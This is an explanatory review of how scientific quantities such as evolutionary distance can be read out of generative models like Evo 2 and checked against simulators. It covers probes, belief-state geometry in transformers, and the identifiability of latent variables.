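# Reading scientific quantities out of generative models, and checking the readings against simulations

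## What it means to read a quantity out of a generative model

A generative model is a neural network trained on a large body of data to produce or predict more data of the same kind, such as the next letter of a genome, the next frame of a video, or missing measurements from a cell. During training, the network develops internal numbers that nobody specified. Researchers now try to use these numbers to recover scientific quantities, such as the evolutionary distance between two species or the position of an object only partly visible to a camera. This is easy to get wrong, because an internal number can rise and fall with a quantity for reasons that have little to do with that quantity.

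### Training, layers and representations

Most of these models learn by one of three tasks. In next-item prediction, the network sees a sequence up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, write the result as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

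Multiplying the factors gives the probability of a whole sequence, and drawing items from them one at a time gives a new sequence. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, works this way. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes its training as next nucleotide prediction, where a nucleotide is one letter of DNA.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger of the two versions of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

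In masked prediction, the training program hides some items anywhere in the sequence, and the network fills them in from the context on both sides. Many protein models learn this way. Image and video models usually learn by denoising. The training program gradually adds random noise to an example until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. Generation then starts from pure noise.

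None of these tasks explicitly involves ancestry, force or disease. A network trained to make good predictions may or may not learn the quantity a scientist wants. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that protein models that are good at filling in masked items consistently failed a benchmark on recovering evolutionary trees, so they seem not to have learned ancestry.

Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers for every position in the sequence, changes it, and passes it on. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Because the list has a fixed length, we can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) uses a small network with eight blocks and vectors of 512 numbers, which gives nine vectors per position, counting the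 input. Training doesn't assign a meaning to any individual number, and a quantity could well be spread across all 512.

A readout is a fixed procedure that turns a representation into an estimate of a named quantity. Evolutionary distance makes a good picture. The interpretability company Goodfire published a readout of it from Evo 2 in August 2025, and *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an independent attempt to repeat the work. For each bacterial species, the second team took several stretches of 4,000 letters, covering about 5% of the genome, and ran them through the smaller Evo 2. At layer 24 of 32 they averaged the vectors over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, so that the model had some context behind it, and then averaged over the stretches. That left one vector of 4,096 numbers per species. With a and b as the vectors of species A and B, a simple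 formula compares them:

d(A, B) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result, d, is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Interpreting d as an evolutionary distance also requires a calibration curve that converts it into the units of an evolutionary tree. This curve is fitted to pairs of species whose separation is already documented. The readout consists of all these steps, including the choice of layer and the averaging. The two attempts differed considerably in how closely their numbers followed the tree.

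### What makes the number a scientific quantity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* draws a distinction that applies here, between an instrument's readings, which are states of the instrument, and measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object, usually with a unit and an uncertainty. For example, the digits on a display are a reading, and "The mass of this object is 20 ± 1 grams" is an outcome. Getting from the reading to the outcome takes assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings, so the same reading can support different outcomes if those assumptions change.

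A reading from the formula above is a scientific quantity only if it stands for something defined outside the model. Evolutionary distance, for example, is defined as the length of the path between two species along the tree of descent, where branch lengths reflect how much mutation has accumulated, commonly as the average number of changes per position. This definition gives the reading a scale and makes it possible for the reading to be wrong. By contrast, a report that some internal direction of Evo 2 is active at strength 3.1 on a given gene may be accurate about Evo 2, but no fact about the gene could contradict it. Not every scientific quantity needs a physical unit (a cell's stage of development may only have an order), but it does need a scale that does not come from the network.

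Defining a quantity outside the model does not by itself give its correct values. The tree used as the reference for bacteria, for example, is itself inferred from the same organisms' sequences, so agreement with it shows only that two ways of processing sequences agree. The encyclopedia discusses an older version of this problem. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury. Calibrating it against an instrument that works on a different principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer, avoids the circularity. A simulator can provide the same kind of independent check for readouts.

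### Simulators and ground truth

Brodjian and colleagues describe a simulator as something that holds a state, advances it by a rule and renders it into observations. In their toy environment, Rayworld, the state consists of eight numbers that give the positions and velocities of two discs on a plane. The rule adds each velocity to the matching position. The rendering casts 128 rays from an observer and records the brightness of whatever each ray hits first. A generative model trained on Rayworld receives only the brightness values. The experimenters also have the eight numbers, so for any frame they can compare a disc's position as read out of the model with its true position.

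This recorded value is the ground truth, and in many sciences field data never include it. Geneticists cannot watch the ancestors of living people reproduce. As Adrion, Cole and colleagues (2020) write in *A community-maintained standard library of population genetic models*, the relevant historical processes "can rarely be observed", so the truth for checking a method has to come from simulation. Baumdicker, Bisschop and colleagues (2021) describe the standard program, msprime, in *Efficient ancestry and mutation simulation with msprime 1.0*. It first generates a family tree for a sample of genomes, with a date for every common ancestor, and then adds mutations along the branches. A real sample provides only the sequences.

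A quantity needs a definition even when the data are simulated and everything about the simulation is known. Adrion and colleagues tested methods that estimate the past size of a single population, using simulated data in which several populations exchanged migrants. No single number in the simulation was the population size, so they used the simulated model to compute the inverse of the rate at which pairs of lineages meet in a common ancestor, and treated that as the true value.

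### Readouts and directly trained estimators

If a simulator can produce data with the true value attached, a network can be trained to output that value. This well-developed approach is called simulation-based inference. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce it with a simulated ball throw. The force is fixed, the angle varies, and a random tailwind and measurement error add noise to the measured distance. They draw 1,000 angles, simulate a throw for each, and train a network on the resulting pairs of angle and distance. Given a distance, the network outputs a probability distribution over angles, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true angle. Once trained, the network handles any new distance immediately, without further simulation.

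In genetics, *Coalescence and translation* (Korfmann, Pope and colleagues, 2026) presents a network of this kind, called cxt. It estimates, for each successive window of 2,000 DNA letters, how long ago two copies of a chromosome last shared an ancestor. It has 10 to 20 million parameters, far fewer than Evo 2, and it learned from simulated genomes labelled with the true times.

The two approaches differ in whether the model is trained to predict the quantity. In cxt, the quantity is the training target, so the labels supply its definition and unit, and training pushes the network to extract whatever information bears on it. The weakness of cxt is that everything it learned came from the simulator. A readout starts with a model trained on real genomes without labels. The simulator's assumptions have not shaped that model's representations, and one trained model can be used for many quantities,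 perhaps including some that nobody knows how to simulate. However, the model was not trained to represent the quantity, so it may not do so.

In practice, the distinction between reading a quantity out of a generative model and training an estimator directly is somewhat blurred. A probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from frozen representations, is itself a directly trained estimator, but it takes the generative model's vectors as input and leaves that model unchanged. Comparing the two approaches is still useful. Where a good simulator exists and the quantity has a name, a directly trained estimator is the obvious alternative to a readout. A readout that does clearly worse is not justified as a way to measure the quantity, though it may still reveal something about the generative model.

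### Five claims

People who report a successful readout can mean very different things by it. For evolutionary distance in a genome model, the possible claims run as follows:

1. The information is present: the representation narrows down the distance, for someone with unlimited means of unscrambling it.
2. It can be decoded: a simple, stated procedure recovers the distance for genomes that played no part in fitting the procedure.
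3. The data determine it: no other distance would account for the sequences equally well.
4. The model uses it: altering the distance within the representation alters the model's predictions accordingly.
5. The reading is right on real data: for actual species, it matches their actual history within the stated error.

Roughly speaking, each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the claims above it. But the claims do not form a chain of implications. For example, a reading could be right about real species even if the model did not use it.

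The weakest claim about a quantity is that a model's representations contain it. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if any function may serve as the decoder, a one-to-one recoding of a representation is exactly as useful as the original. An encrypted genome file therefore contains everything about a species' ancestry that the plain file does. Showing that a network's vectors "contain" evolutionary distance in this sense reveals very little about the network.

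Restricting the decoder makes decoding a real test. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures what a restricted decoder can extract as the initial uncertainty about the quantity minus the decoder's remaining prediction error. By this measure, a later layer can hold more usable information than an earlier one, even though processing can never add information in the strict sense. Brixi and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on Evo 2's representations to mark which letters of a genome belong to exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA message, and tested them on eight held-out species.

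A probe can decode a quantity even when the data don't determine it. In the ball-throw example, a distance of 13 meters fits both a low throw and a high one, and Deistler and colleagues' network returns a distribution with two peaks. If everyone in the training set threw low, a probe would decode the angle well, even on new throws by the same people, but only because none of them throws high. If the set contains both kinds of throw, a probe fitted by least squares returns an average of the two angles, at which the ball would have flown well past 13 meters.

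To find out whether a model uses a quantity, one has to intervene on the model's representation. In Rayworld, probes decode the discs' positions and velocities well. Brodjian and colleagues changed the representation so that the probe would decode a new position for one disc, but the model's next frame mostly did not show the disc there. They conclude only that editing through these probes does not reliably control the model. A different editing method, which maps the simulator's state directly to a representation, did move the disc.

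The claim about real data is the hardest to check, because the true value is usually unknown. Korfmann and colleagues tested a version of cxt trained only on populations of constant size. Its mean squared error was 0.25 on further populations of that kind, but 0.75 on a population whose size rose and fell. The simulator was misspecified for this population, meaning that its assumptions differed from the process that produced the data. Training on a wider range of histories reduced the error to 0.18. These errors could be computed only because the fluctuating population was also simulated. For a real species, the narrowly trained version would still have returned dates, but nobody could have measured how wrong they were. A readout calibrated on simulations runs the same risk of undetected error on real data.

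### Why people want readouts, and what a false one costs

One reason to read quantities out of a generative model is to obtain new scientific measurements. Models trained on large scientific collections may have learned regularities that no one has described, but their vectors, as *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, "do not directly provide reusable scientific measurements". In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) search the representations of clinical models for features that might serve as early markers of disease. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a reusable algorithm for blood-cell development from a model of single cells. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments, and a simple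 classifier built on that finding generalized to an independent group of patients.

The other motive is to check the models themselves. A laboratory that relies on a model's predictions would like to know whether they rest on biology or on some quirk of the dataset. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that interpretability research interprets the model, "not the *world*", which matters for both motives. It cites an analysis of single-cell models whose internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. That finding is useful to someone checking the model, but it means that someone hoping to learn about gene regulation can't read it off those circuits.

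The harm from a false reading depends on who acts on it. Goodfire has trained a probe on Evo 2's frozen representations to predict whether a genetic variant is likely to cause disease, and its database covers all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public archive of human variants. An error in these predictions could affect a patient. Errors about the distant past do harm more slowly, because no later event exposes them. Adrion and colleagues mention that one family of methods, applied to human genomes, has suggested large ancestral populations and sharp contractions more than 100,000 years ago. Methods based on a different summary of the same kind of data have not detected them, and researchers cannot check either result by counting the ancient populations directly.

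## What a model must keep in order to predict

A readout can only work if the quantity has left some trace in the representation. One general argument for expecting a trace comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past a predictor needs. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved its central theorems. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, then tested it on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The argument runs as follows:

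1. The data come from a process with a hidden state.
2. Predicting them as well as possible takes a summary of the past that loses nothing about the future.
3. The smallest such summary is the causal state of the process.
4. So a model that predicts nearly as well as possible must carry at least the causal state.

The mathematics of the causal state is sound, but it is difficult to define what counts as a hidden state and to extend results about a perfect predictor to a trained network.

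### Hidden states and beliefs

One simple hidden Markov model has two states, A and B. At each step it emits a signal, then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. The signal is "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise "0". An observer sees only the signals.

The observer can't see the state but can keep track of how probable each state is. These probabilities, given everything observed so far, are the belief state. Suppose the belief in A starts at 0.5 and the first signal is "1". Bayes' rule gives

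(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The process may now switch, so before the next signal the belief in A falls to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "1" raises it to 0.592 / 0.644, or 0.92, whereas a "0" would have lowered it to 0.42. Shai and colleagues write the weighing of the signal and the possible switch as one formula, which here goes straight from 0.5 to 0.74:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

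The row η holds the belief in each state. For each pair of states, the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting signal x and moving from the first state to the second. Dividing by the total makes the new beliefs add up to one.

The belief in A never rises above about 0.96, however many "1"s arrive in a row, because the process could always have just switched. So even from a perfect predictor, we can read out only a probability for the state. If a probe identified the state correctly every time, that would point to a leak in the experiment.

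Shai and colleagues note that any collection of sequences can be written as the output of a hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states and statistics that change over time. So it assumes very little to say that a genome or a video comes from such a process. Infinitely many different hidden Markov models produce exactly the same data, so the data can't identify one hidden state as the real one. The theorems also need more than a hidden state. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume discrete values, discrete time, exactly known probabilities and statistics that don't change over time, and they did not know how to relax the last assumption in a useful way.

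### The smallest sufficient summary

A summary of the past is a sufficient statistic for the future if knowing the rest of the past would not improve any forecast. Writing I for the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another, the condition is

I[future; summary] = I[future; past]

The whole past trivially satisfies this condition, and the belief state also satisfies it in the two-state example. The number of "1"s does not, because their order matters too. A "1" followed by a "0" leaves the belief in A at 0.42, while a "0" followed by a "1" leaves it at 0.58.

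To get the causal state, one merges all pasts whose differences don't matter. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

for every possible future. In the terms of *What Is a Macrostate?*, this is the coarsest way of dividing up histories that still predicts fully. The proof that nothing coarser will do is short. Suppose a rival summary lumps together two pasts with different prospects. Its forecast for the lump has to be a mixture of two distributions, and a mixture of different distributions is more uncertain than its ingredients are on average, so the rival predicts worse. A rival that predicts equally well may split causal states into smaller pieces, but (leaving aside histories of probability zero) it can't straddle them. The causal state can therefore always be worked out from any sufficient summary.

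Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use "causal" in an "extremely weak sense", meaning only that one kind of event regularly follows another. Kim (2026) explains in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that, without further assumptions or experiments, predicting what one passively observes is not enough to determine what would happen under a different action. A cell model could therefore hold the causal state of its training data and still be wrong about the effect of a drug.

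The definition also covers futures of every length, whereas training usually scores only the next item. Shai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that repeats a three-letter cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees "10" can't yet tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a cycle. Both should give even odds on the next letter. For the letter after that, the first observer should be certain of a 0, and the second should expect a 1 three times out of four. A predictor that kept only its next-letter probabilities couldn't distinguish the two cases, so its forecast for the later letter would be wrong in at least one of them.

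This argument nearly proves that a recurrent network must keep the distinction, because the network carries only a single vector from step to step and loses whatever that vector drops. A transformer can look back at every earlier position, so it could discard the distinction and rebuild it from the letters when needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the information is present somewhere across the layers.

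Once the observer who saw "10" has found the place in the cycle, that kind of uncertainty doesn't come back. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such uncertain states transient, and calls the states that the process keeps revisiting recurrent. This is a reason to take readings late in a sequence, as the team that compared bacterial genomes in Evo 2 did.

### From a perfect predictor to a trained network

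By the theorem, the causal state can be computed from any sufficient summary, but the computation may be hard. A network that merely stored its whole input would have a sufficient summary. Shai and colleagues cite a less trivial case, a transformer with hand-chosen weights from which no linear map recovers the belief states, even though it predicts one of their test processes perfectly. If trained networks do represent belief states linearly, that is a result of training, and experiments have to establish it.

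Low prediction error shows that a network tracks the causal state only if the error is low enough to rule out simpler summaries of the history. In the two-state example, a forecaster that remembers only the last signal always gives a "1" a probability of 0.64 of being followed by another "1", but after a long run of "1"s the correct probability is 0.72. Averaged over all histories, its loss is still only about 0.03 bits per signal above the minimum of about 0.91 bits, even though it keeps two belief states and an optimal forecaster needs infinitely many.

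The most serious limit on readouts, which applies even to a perfect predictor, is that the causal state can be coarser than the simulator's state. Suppose the simulator splits state A into A₁ and A₂, which have the same signal probabilities and the same chances of moving to B. The simulator can record which of them holds at every step, but no signal will ever depend on it. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives the general condition under which beliefs about a generator are redundant in this way, so that a predictor can merge them. Similarly, the mass of a light planet has practically no effect on its path around a star, so a perfect predictor of orbits can do without it. A model can therefore predict perfectly and still lack a variable that the simulator records. The argument that a predictor must keep a variable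 applies only to variables that affect later observations, such as the velocities in Rayworld.

### The fractal test

Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3 because its belief states form a shape that nobody would expect to find by accident. It has three hidden states and three letters. In their version, each state persists with probability 0.9 and has its own most likely letter, which accompanies it 85% of the time. A belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and after many letters the reachable beliefs form a fractal. The update formula gives this fractal exactly, before anyone trains a network.

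They then trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, to predict the next letter. For every possible input they recorded the vector a at the last layer, computed the correct belief b, and fitted the best linear map

b ≈ W a + c

The map picked out a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the fractal appeared in that plane, with each input close to its predicted position.

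The fit needs controls because a linear map from 64 dimensions to two has a lot of freedom. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the experimenters kept the fractal but shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

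But Mess3 is a limited test, because its belief states and next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other. A network that represented only its next prediction would show the same fractal. The second process in the paper is more informative. It emits two random bits, then a third that records whether they differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-letter probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-letter probabilities (0.31). The match appeared only when the experimenters joined the vectors of all layers, so a readout restricted to one layer could have missed a quantity that the network represented.

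### What later work changed

The 2024 experiment left open how a transformer arrives at these beliefs. The update formula works one letter at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism handles all earlier letters at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention uses a simplified rule. It starts from the belief one would hold with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier letter, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. These corrections ignore interactions between the letters. The resulting beliefs also form a fractal, but its shape is wrong until the next part of the network corrects it. Intricate structure in a middle layer can therefore reflect an unfinished calculation and the limits of attention, rather than the structure of the process.

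Riechers and colleagues showed that the hidden state a network represents need not be a list of alternatives with a probability for each, which is how most simulators would record a state. One of their processes needs only a single quantum bit of memory to generate, but no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce it. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on its output arranged their vectors like states of the quantum bit. Similarities between the mapped vectors matched those between the quantum states with an R² of at least 0.99, while a conventional approximation based on the last three letters reached 0.56 at best. The networks contain nothing quantum, but they represented the most compact linear description of the process.

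Much of science concerns systems with several parts, and the results for these are mixed. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of letters. Joint beliefs about all five vary in 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10 in total. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's vectors, and the network kept the parts in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This is encouraging for reading out one part at a time.

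The experimenters then replaced some of the letters with random ones. This made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still learned to track them separately within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded to recover the lost information, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the separate form. This is direct evidence against the idea that a network must keep a sufficient summary to predict well. It also shows that a neat division into parts can come from the network's own tendencies rather than from the process.

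In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the work to parts that react to each other. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simple agents, each responding to the other's last action, and decoded the belief about each agent with R² of at least 0.992. When they overwrote the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although the method did not work for every process they tried. They also showed theoretically that recording the behaviour more coarsely can destroy the separation between the beliefs, and most scientific measurements are coarse in some way. They showed too that any joint process can be described as two agents in feedback, so finding two separate beliefs in a network does not establish that the world contains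 two agents.

These networks were all small and trained only on the test process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result holds for general-purpose language models. They gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced one belief with another inside the model, its predictions shifted to match, but inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect.

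Comparisons in the same paper temper these figures. For Mess3, as before, linear probes cannot distinguish beliefs from next-letter probabilities. For two of the other three families of processes, the probes recovered more than next-letter probabilities could explain, but the models' predictions were typically only as good as those of a forecaster that uses just the last three to five letters. When the input had no structure beyond that between adjacent letters, probes for beliefs computed from recent letters still scored surprisingly high in three of the four families. Short-range patterns can therefore account for much of a high R². The evidence for belief tracking is the amount by which the score exceeds what those patterns produce, and in some settings there was no such excess.

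Nobody can yet run this test in full on a model of genomes or cells. The belief states of a realistic process would need far more dimensions than the model's vectors have. Shai and colleagues point out that this is true even for board games such as Othello. The model would therefore have to compress the belief states, and nobody knows which distinctions would survive. For large processes, computing the correct beliefs to compare against is also infeasible.

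## Whether the data fix the coordinates of the hidden variables

The argument from prediction shows that a good predictor must carry certain information about the past, but not which coordinates it uses. A network that tracks two discs could store the position of each, or the sum and difference of the positions, and predict equally well. The choice matters little to someone who knows the true positions in some examples and can fit a probe to them. But someone who hopes to discover a new variable inside a network needs to know whether that variable belongs to the process or only to one of many equivalent descriptions of it. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability.

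### Exact identifiability, and identifiability "up to" something

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters θ always give different distributions of the data x:

P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every x ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂

One of their counterexamples is a simulated coin. The program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No estimation method can tell these two cases apart, even with infinitely many tosses.

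Models with hidden variables rarely pass this test, so researchers usually ask for less. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define a model as identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two versions that give the same data differ only by a transformation from that class. The class determines how much has to come from outside before the recovered variables ẑ can serve as measurements of the true variables z:

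| The data fix z up to | Relation between ẑ and z | What a calibration must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | ẑ is z reordered, with some signs flipped | Which variable is which, and which direction is positive |
| Order, sign and scale | Each ẑᵢ is a multiple of one zⱼ | The same, plus a unit for each variable |
| A monotonic function of each variable | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(zⱼ) | The same, plus a whole calibration curve for each variable |
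| An affine map | ẑ = Az + c | For each quantity, n weights and an offset, so at least n + 1 labelled examples |
| Any invertible map | ẑ = h(z) | A nonlinear decoder for the whole space |

An affine map of a single variable only changes its scale and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When there are several variables, the map can also mix them, so that every recovered number depends on every true variable. A linear probe can undo the mixing if labelled examples exist. Without labels, there is no reason to attach a physical meaning to any individual number in ẑ.

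### Why independent Gaussians have no axes

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, standing for two properties of a cell, say its size and its age in standardized units. Now turn the axes through an angle θ:

z₁′ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ
z₂′ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. If one decoder turns (z₁, z₂) into measurements of the cell, a second decoder can rotate the new pair back and then apply the first. Both decoders produce the same data with the same probabilities. If the original variables are size and age and the rotation is 45 degrees, the second decoder's variables are (size − age)/√2 and (size + age)/√2, and size and age cannot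 be identified as the real variables from any amount of data.

The variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative model, has this symmetry. Its encoder compresses each example into a few numbers, the latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the example from them. The usual version assumes the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the model stays unidentifiable under any other fixed distribution of the latent variables.

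If the mixing is linear, the data can fix the coordinates of independent variables that are non-Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent because a point near the far left corner must have a height near zero. The coordinates are independent only along the original axes, or quarter turns and reflections of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover non-Gaussian variables from linear mixtures, up to order, sign and scale.

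### The impossibility results

Most scientific data mix their hidden variables nonlinearly, and then independence fails to pick out the axes whatever the distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 by generalizing a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. Take two observed variables, such as height and weight, and define

g(h, w) = P(weight < w | height = h)

Here g is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, g is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height, and the two variables together account for all the data. But starting from weight and taking height percentiles would work equally well, as would starting from any smooth mixture of the two. The construction assumes that the examples are separate draws with no order in time.

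Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, carried the argument over to disentanglement, the aim of learning a representation in which each number responds to just one factor behind the data. They proved that for two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f that leave the distribution unchanged while

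∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

So f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet changing any one factor changes every entry of f(z). Suppose a method has found a perfectly disentangled representation of z. A second generative model, with f(z) as its factors, produces identical data, and relative to those factors the same representation is completely entangled. The method uses only the data, so it returns the same representation for both models, and that representation can't be disentangled for both.

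The theorem covers arbitrary processes, but real ones may have structure that a suitable network happens to favour. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether existing methods recover the true factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the variational autoencoder with six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and regularization strength mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. So if a researcher trains many models and reports the one whose latent variable best matches a known quantity, the match is partly a result of using the labels to choose the model.

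### What restores the axes

Each of the known remedies adds information or an assumption that a rotated description would violate.

One remedy is an auxiliary variable, meaning something observed alongside the data that changes how the hidden variables behave, such as the time segment or the class of the sample. In the rotation example, suppose that in a second batch of cells the variance of z₁ rises to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1. The rotated variables now have covariance (4 − 1) sin θ cos θ, which is 1.5 at 45 degrees. They are no longer independent within the batch, so the data rule them out. Khemakhem and colleagues extend this to nonlinear mixing. Their theorem assumes that

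- the hidden variables are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian;
- the mixing never sends two hidden states to the same point, apart from well-behaved added noise;
- with n hidden variables, each with k changing parameters, the auxiliary variable takes at least nk + 1 values that change those parameters in sufficiently different ways.

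In most cases this determines the hidden variables except for their order and a separate function applied to each one. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models one recovers only the square of each variable, so its sign is lost. If the variables are Gaussian and only their means change from batch to batch, the data still don't determine the rotation, because a rotated model with rotated means fits them equally well.

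Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five hidden variables and 40 segments. The variables they recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three ordinary variational autoencoders failed to recover the true variables. The published paper also claimed the theorem for discrete observations, but the team later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete observations. This matters for genomics because sequence letters and molecule counts are discrete.

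Time structure can fix the coordinates in a similar way. Suppose successive values of z₁ have a correlation of 0.9 and successive values of z₂ a correlation of 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the previous value of the other, so the two are not independent over time. If z₁ and z₂ had the same correlation with their own previous values, this cross-correlation would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a nonlinear version that fixes each variable up to a monotonic function if the variables depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

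Interventions give more precise information, because the experimenter knows that something changed. If switching off a gene moves only z₁, the cloud of cells shifts along a single line, and that line is a natural candidate for an axis. The data are still consistent with the rotated description, in which the same experiment shifts two variables at once. A further assumption of sparsity, that each intervention affects few variables, excludes that description. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) builds a single-cell model on this assumption. If a gene in fact affects both size and age, the assumption selects the wrong axis. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) gives a theorem for such experiments. The theorem determines the part of the cell's state that perturbations leave alone only up to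 a linear map and a shift, and it determines the noise variables underlying the part that responds up to order and scale.

Sparsity can also apply to the mixing, for instance by limiting how many measurements each hidden variable can affect. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) combines sparsity with time structure to identify concepts in a language model up to order and scale, assuming the concepts combine linearly to form the model's activations.

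### Results for next-token and self-supervised models

Large generative models were not designed with any of these remedies in mind, but their training tasks do constrain them somewhat. A next-token model ends by comparing the vector f(x) for the context with a vector g(y) for each possible next item:

log p(y | x) = f(x) · g(y) − log Z(x)

Subtracting the same expression for a reference item y₀ removes Z:

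log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives identical probabilities, the right-hand sides must agree for every y. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span the space in both models, solving these equations gives f(x) = A f′(x), with one matrix A for all contexts. So two perfect next-token models have the same final-layer vectors up to a linear map.

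The spanning condition is a serious restriction for a genome model, because four letters give only three independent differences. The argument therefore fixes at most three directions in a final vector that may have thousands of dimensions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an optimal next-token predictor can still vary in directions that its output layer ignores. The theorem also requires the probabilities to match exactly, which never happens in practice. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output probabilities nearly match but whose representations differ by a nonlinear map.

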